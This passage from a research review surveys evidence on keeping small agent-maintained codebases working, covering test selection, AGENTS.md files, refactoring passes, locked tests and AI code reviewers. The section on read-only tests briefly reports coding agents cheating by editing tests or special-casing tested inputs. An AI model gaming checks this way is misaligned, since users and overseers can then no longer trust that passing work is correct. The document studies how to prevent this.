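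Slashdot covered Ars Technica's report on the study under the headline *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The headline is a little too strong, since the data are consistent with an increase of up to 12%. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) likewise found that only part of the gain in coding reached releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't.

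Neither study shows that agents' code breaks more often. Output can also stall because people need time to decide what to build, or because a product has a limited number of users.

### Small codebases that agents mostly maintain

None of these studies follows a small program that agents maintain with little human help. The project records come from repositories with at least 100 or 500 stars, and the company data come from firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering teams. People often maintain even the files that agents create. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study of 508 such files in which people made 83.2% of all commits, although some of those commits may be agents' work that wasn't labelled as such.

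It is hard to predict how the results would change for a program like the invoicing tool. More faults would get into the code without a reviewer, but fewer people would notice them because the program has few users. A small project could therefore have more faults than a popular one and still have a lower rate of follow-up fixes.

Liu and colleagues mention one repository, Anthropic's claudes-c-compiler, in which an agent did most of the work. Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. This is a useful record of building a large program quickly, but it doesn't cover small changes over months or years of use.

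A small project's commit history could provide much better evidence. Researchers could run the tests that existed after each change on every later version, leaving out tests for behaviour that somebody deliberately changed. This would measure cumulative resolution in a real project and show how long each regression lasted. The project's issues and messages might also show whether a user, a maintainer or the agent first noticed each regression. If an agent wrote most of the tests, researchers would need to add independent ones, because the agent's tests may share the mistakes in its code.

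## Practices meant to prevent the failures

Most of these failures have obvious remedies: running the old tests, writing the rules down, tidying the code, locking the tests, or having someone review each patch. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but usually one at a time and on single changes.

### Running the earlier tests

In a large project, the full test suite can take too long to run after every edit, so an agent needs to know which tests its change could affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that analyzes the code and lists the tests related to each source file. The agent is given a 20-line instruction to make its fix, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

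They tried it on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. They also tried leaving out the list and telling the agent to write tests before the code, a practice called test-driven development.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Patches submitted | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31% | 86 | 562 (6.08%) | 26 |
| Told to write tests first | 31% | 75 | 799 (9.94%) | 25 |
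| Also given the list of related tests | 29% | 74 | 155 (1.82%) | 25 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need a procedure. The evidence is weaker than the total of 407 avoided test failures suggests, because the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Two tasks from the Astropy library account for 390 of those failures. In one, the agent broke all 322 existing tests with the ordinary prompt and 12 with the list of tests to check. In the other, it broke all 80 with the ordinary prompt and submitted nothing with the list. The list may have prevented two very large failures without making ordinary regressions less common.

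An agent working on a small program can usually run the whole test suite. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the visible tests also showed the agent names and conventions that the next request relied on, so some of the gain of four or five points may have come from reading the tests. All the starting code had passed its earlier tests, so the experiment couldn't measure how much visible tests help when the code already has an unnoticed fault.

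In another experiment, the researchers told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let it attempt one repair. Across ten models, the average share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. Depending on the model, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. However, the repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point.

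Earlier tests alone would trigger that message much less often. In most of the failed requests in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the agent only missed a new requirement, which the earlier tests don't cover. Once somebody adds a test for that requirement, the suite can stop the fault from being passed on. Running the whole suite doesn't catch behavioural drift, since no test covers the behaviour that changed.

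Asking the agent for more tests doesn't reliably fill these gaps. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, a difference that chance could explain. The agents' test files had more statements that printed values than statements that checked them. The researchers graded only single changes, so they couldn't measure whether tests left in the repository protect later work.

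Wrong test results can also do harm. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), test-driven methods improved web applications that agents built from scratch, but wrong results sometimes led the agent to use up its attempts on unnecessary repairs. Occasional false alarms are tolerable, since rejecting one correct request in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points for Cuadron and Gupta's agents.

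### Instruction files

The harness gives the agent an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in every session. This file could preserve rules such as the accountant's column order.

Most experiments have instead tested whether these files help agents complete single tasks, and they have found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21) and the cost by up to 19%. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 2 points and raised the cost by 23%. Both changes in success rate could be due to chance.

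The agents followed the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when it was named in the file and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests. But overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no effect on success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but the study had only 17 tasks and could easily have missed even a large effect. In one project, the context file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran it 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file.

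The evidence on cost is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with an AGENTS.md file produced about 20% less output and finished about 20% sooner. The agents and tasks differed from those in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, and output is only part of the cost.

None of these experiments tests whether a rule still holds after a series of changes, although EvoCode-Bench's few tasks with a requirements document are encouraging. An agent may also disobey a written rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool that raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written rules into automatic checks. The column order should therefore have a test as well as a sentence in the file.

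An outdated instruction file can mislead the agent. The same work cites an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex followed outdated instructions in about 90% of their choices. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites another experiment in which explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance. Both findings support keeping the file short and up to date.

### Separate refactoring passes

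A refactoring pass is meant to reduce complexity and duplication before they make later changes harder. In SlopCodeBench, prompting agents to write cleaner code reduced erosion but did not make the programs more correct. Those agents were adding features at the same time, so the result may not apply to a separate refactoring pass.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested refactoring in isolation. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B refactored 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contests, once using only its own judgement and once with a tool that reported CodeHealth problems. The agent had no tests to run.

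| Language | Works afterwards: no tool | Works afterwards: tool | Works and scores higher: no tool | Works and scores higher: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

Without the tool, the agent mostly renamed things. With it, the agent split up many more large functions, but used three to five times as many tokens. The agent also often replaced one problem with another, and in Java the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. The tool comes from CodeScene, Borg's employer, and the experiment used the same score to guide the agent and to judge the result.

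The failure rates matter more than the scores. Even without the tool, 18% to 38% of refactoring attempts did not end with a working program. A stronger model with access to tests would probably do much better, but these failure rates are a good reason not to refactor code that has no tests.

In real projects, *Agentic Refactoring* found small structural gains. For example, mid-sized changes shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines. Neither study gave an agent another request afterwards, so neither shows that refactoring makes the next change more likely to succeed.

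### Tests that the agent can't edit

Making the test files read-only stops agents from editing them, which is the most direct form of tampering. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench, agents did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. The restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still write code that treated the tested case differently from all others. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

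If a request makes an old test wrong, the user could correct that test before the agent starts and then lock the file. This would also give the agent a correct example to work towards.

### Review by a second agent

A second agent might catch mistakes that the tests miss. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and for each of these the same model had also written a correct implementation of the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests.

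| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Across all ten models, the verdict was right 53% of the time. GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdict was almost no help in telling them apart. The GPT models approved their own code more often, whether it was right or wrong. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore make the review stricter without making it more accurate. These were difficult cases, because the agents that wrote the wrong code had already failed to notice the mistakes.

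*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports better results. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Stricter tests and a check of every label identified 55 of them as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 27 of 315 correct submissions (8.6%), and an Opus review cost about nine cents on average.

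The researchers count about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests as wrong. If Opus at high effort rejected correct patches at the 8.6% average rate, about 9% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. That reduction is useful for the price, but too small to justify relying on Opus's review alone. The true error rate is uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the issue may not require what the stricter tests check.

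Better evidence helps reviewers more than a larger model does. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six reviewers the results of the official tests. Five of the six then caught more faults and rejected fewer correct patches, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. However, giving reviewers these results is close to giving them the answer, and in ordinary work the hard part is producing such a decisive test.

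Reviewers may do better on very small programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), an agent reviewing short programs accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a review before submission helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, and that some reviews did harm by replacing working drafts with failing ones. It seems safer to have the reviewer report a suspected fault, ideally with an input that triggers it, than to let it rewrite the code.

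### Whether people still need to review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as reviewers of most changes. People review code to find faults, enforce standards, share knowledge and keep the team informed, and he says agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. He regards human review of agent-written code as a dead end. Agents produce more code than people can read carefully, so reviewers approve patches because they look plausible and the tests pass.

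He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, code for which a named person is legally responsible, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. In a small project, the last group could include many changes, such as those that depend on the accountant's column order if nobody has written it down.

To address missed faults, Monperrus proposes that several independent agents should have to agree, but this doesn't help with a fault that all of them miss. He presents no new data, and his case for agents' ability relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write patches. Cuadron and Gupta's models completed 66% to 84% of their requests but were still poor judges of finished work.

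*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) suggests that this may be common. In 109 of 139 cases where people and AI had reviewed the same agent instruction file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three AI reviewers together raised 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Instruction files aren't program code, and this test did not count problems that only the AI found. But many of the human concerns were about whether a rule was true, up to date or needed, which is hard to judge from the text alone.

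People also find faults in code that passes its tests. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches they saw. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The experts looked only at patches on which two AI ratings differed widely, so they may have missed other incomplete patches. Sending disputed patches to a person is a sensible way to use limited reviewing time.

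Monperrus's claim that human review is often superficial is better supported. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had comments only from agents and 8.1% only from people. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), comments about understanding the code made up 31% of people's feedback on human-written code but only 17% of their feedback on agent-written code.

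The evidence supports using agents as additional reviewers, but not yet as replacements for people. The argument about volume also matters less in a project with a few small changes a week. The user may not have to read every line, because someone who knows what the invoice should say can spot a wrong total by running the program. Cuadron and Gupta recommend trying each feature before requesting the next and telling the agent about any problems.

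### A procedure for a small project

No experiment has tested the following steps together. The label "experiment" means at least one experiment supports the step itself, and "judgement" means the step is only a reasonable inference from the evidence.

| Step | Failure it targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep current rules and prohibitions in a short file, and update it with each change. | Forgotten requirements | Judgement; experiments show that agents usually follow such files |
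| 2. Start a new session for each request and run the full suite before editing. | Inherited failures, compaction | Judgement; Pan and colleagues also advise running earlier tests after every change |
| 3. Write down a few expected results, including for bad input, and turn them into tests. | Misread requests, behavioural drift | Judgement |
| 4. Update any test that the request makes wrong, then make the existing tests read-only. | Test tampering | Experiment for locking the tests; judgement for updating them first |
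| 5. Have the agent search for other code that implements the same rule. | Duplicated logic | Judgement |
| 6. Run the full suite after the last edit. | Regressions | Experiment, though the direct evidence is limited |
| 7. Have a second agent look for faults at high effort, and check what it reports. | Faults that the tests miss | Experiment, with mixed results |
| 8. Try the feature before making the next request, and describe any fault to the agent. | Mistakes that later changes would inherit | Experiment, in which hidden tests took the place of the user |
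| 9. Refactor separately, only when the code is getting in the way and has good tests. | Growing complexity | Judgement |

For the rounding request, the user would add a test that both the screen and the CSV export show a total of €1.16. The agent would then search for `tax_rate` to find the export's separate calculation. Before asking for anything else, the user would open the three-line invoice, export it and compare the two totals.
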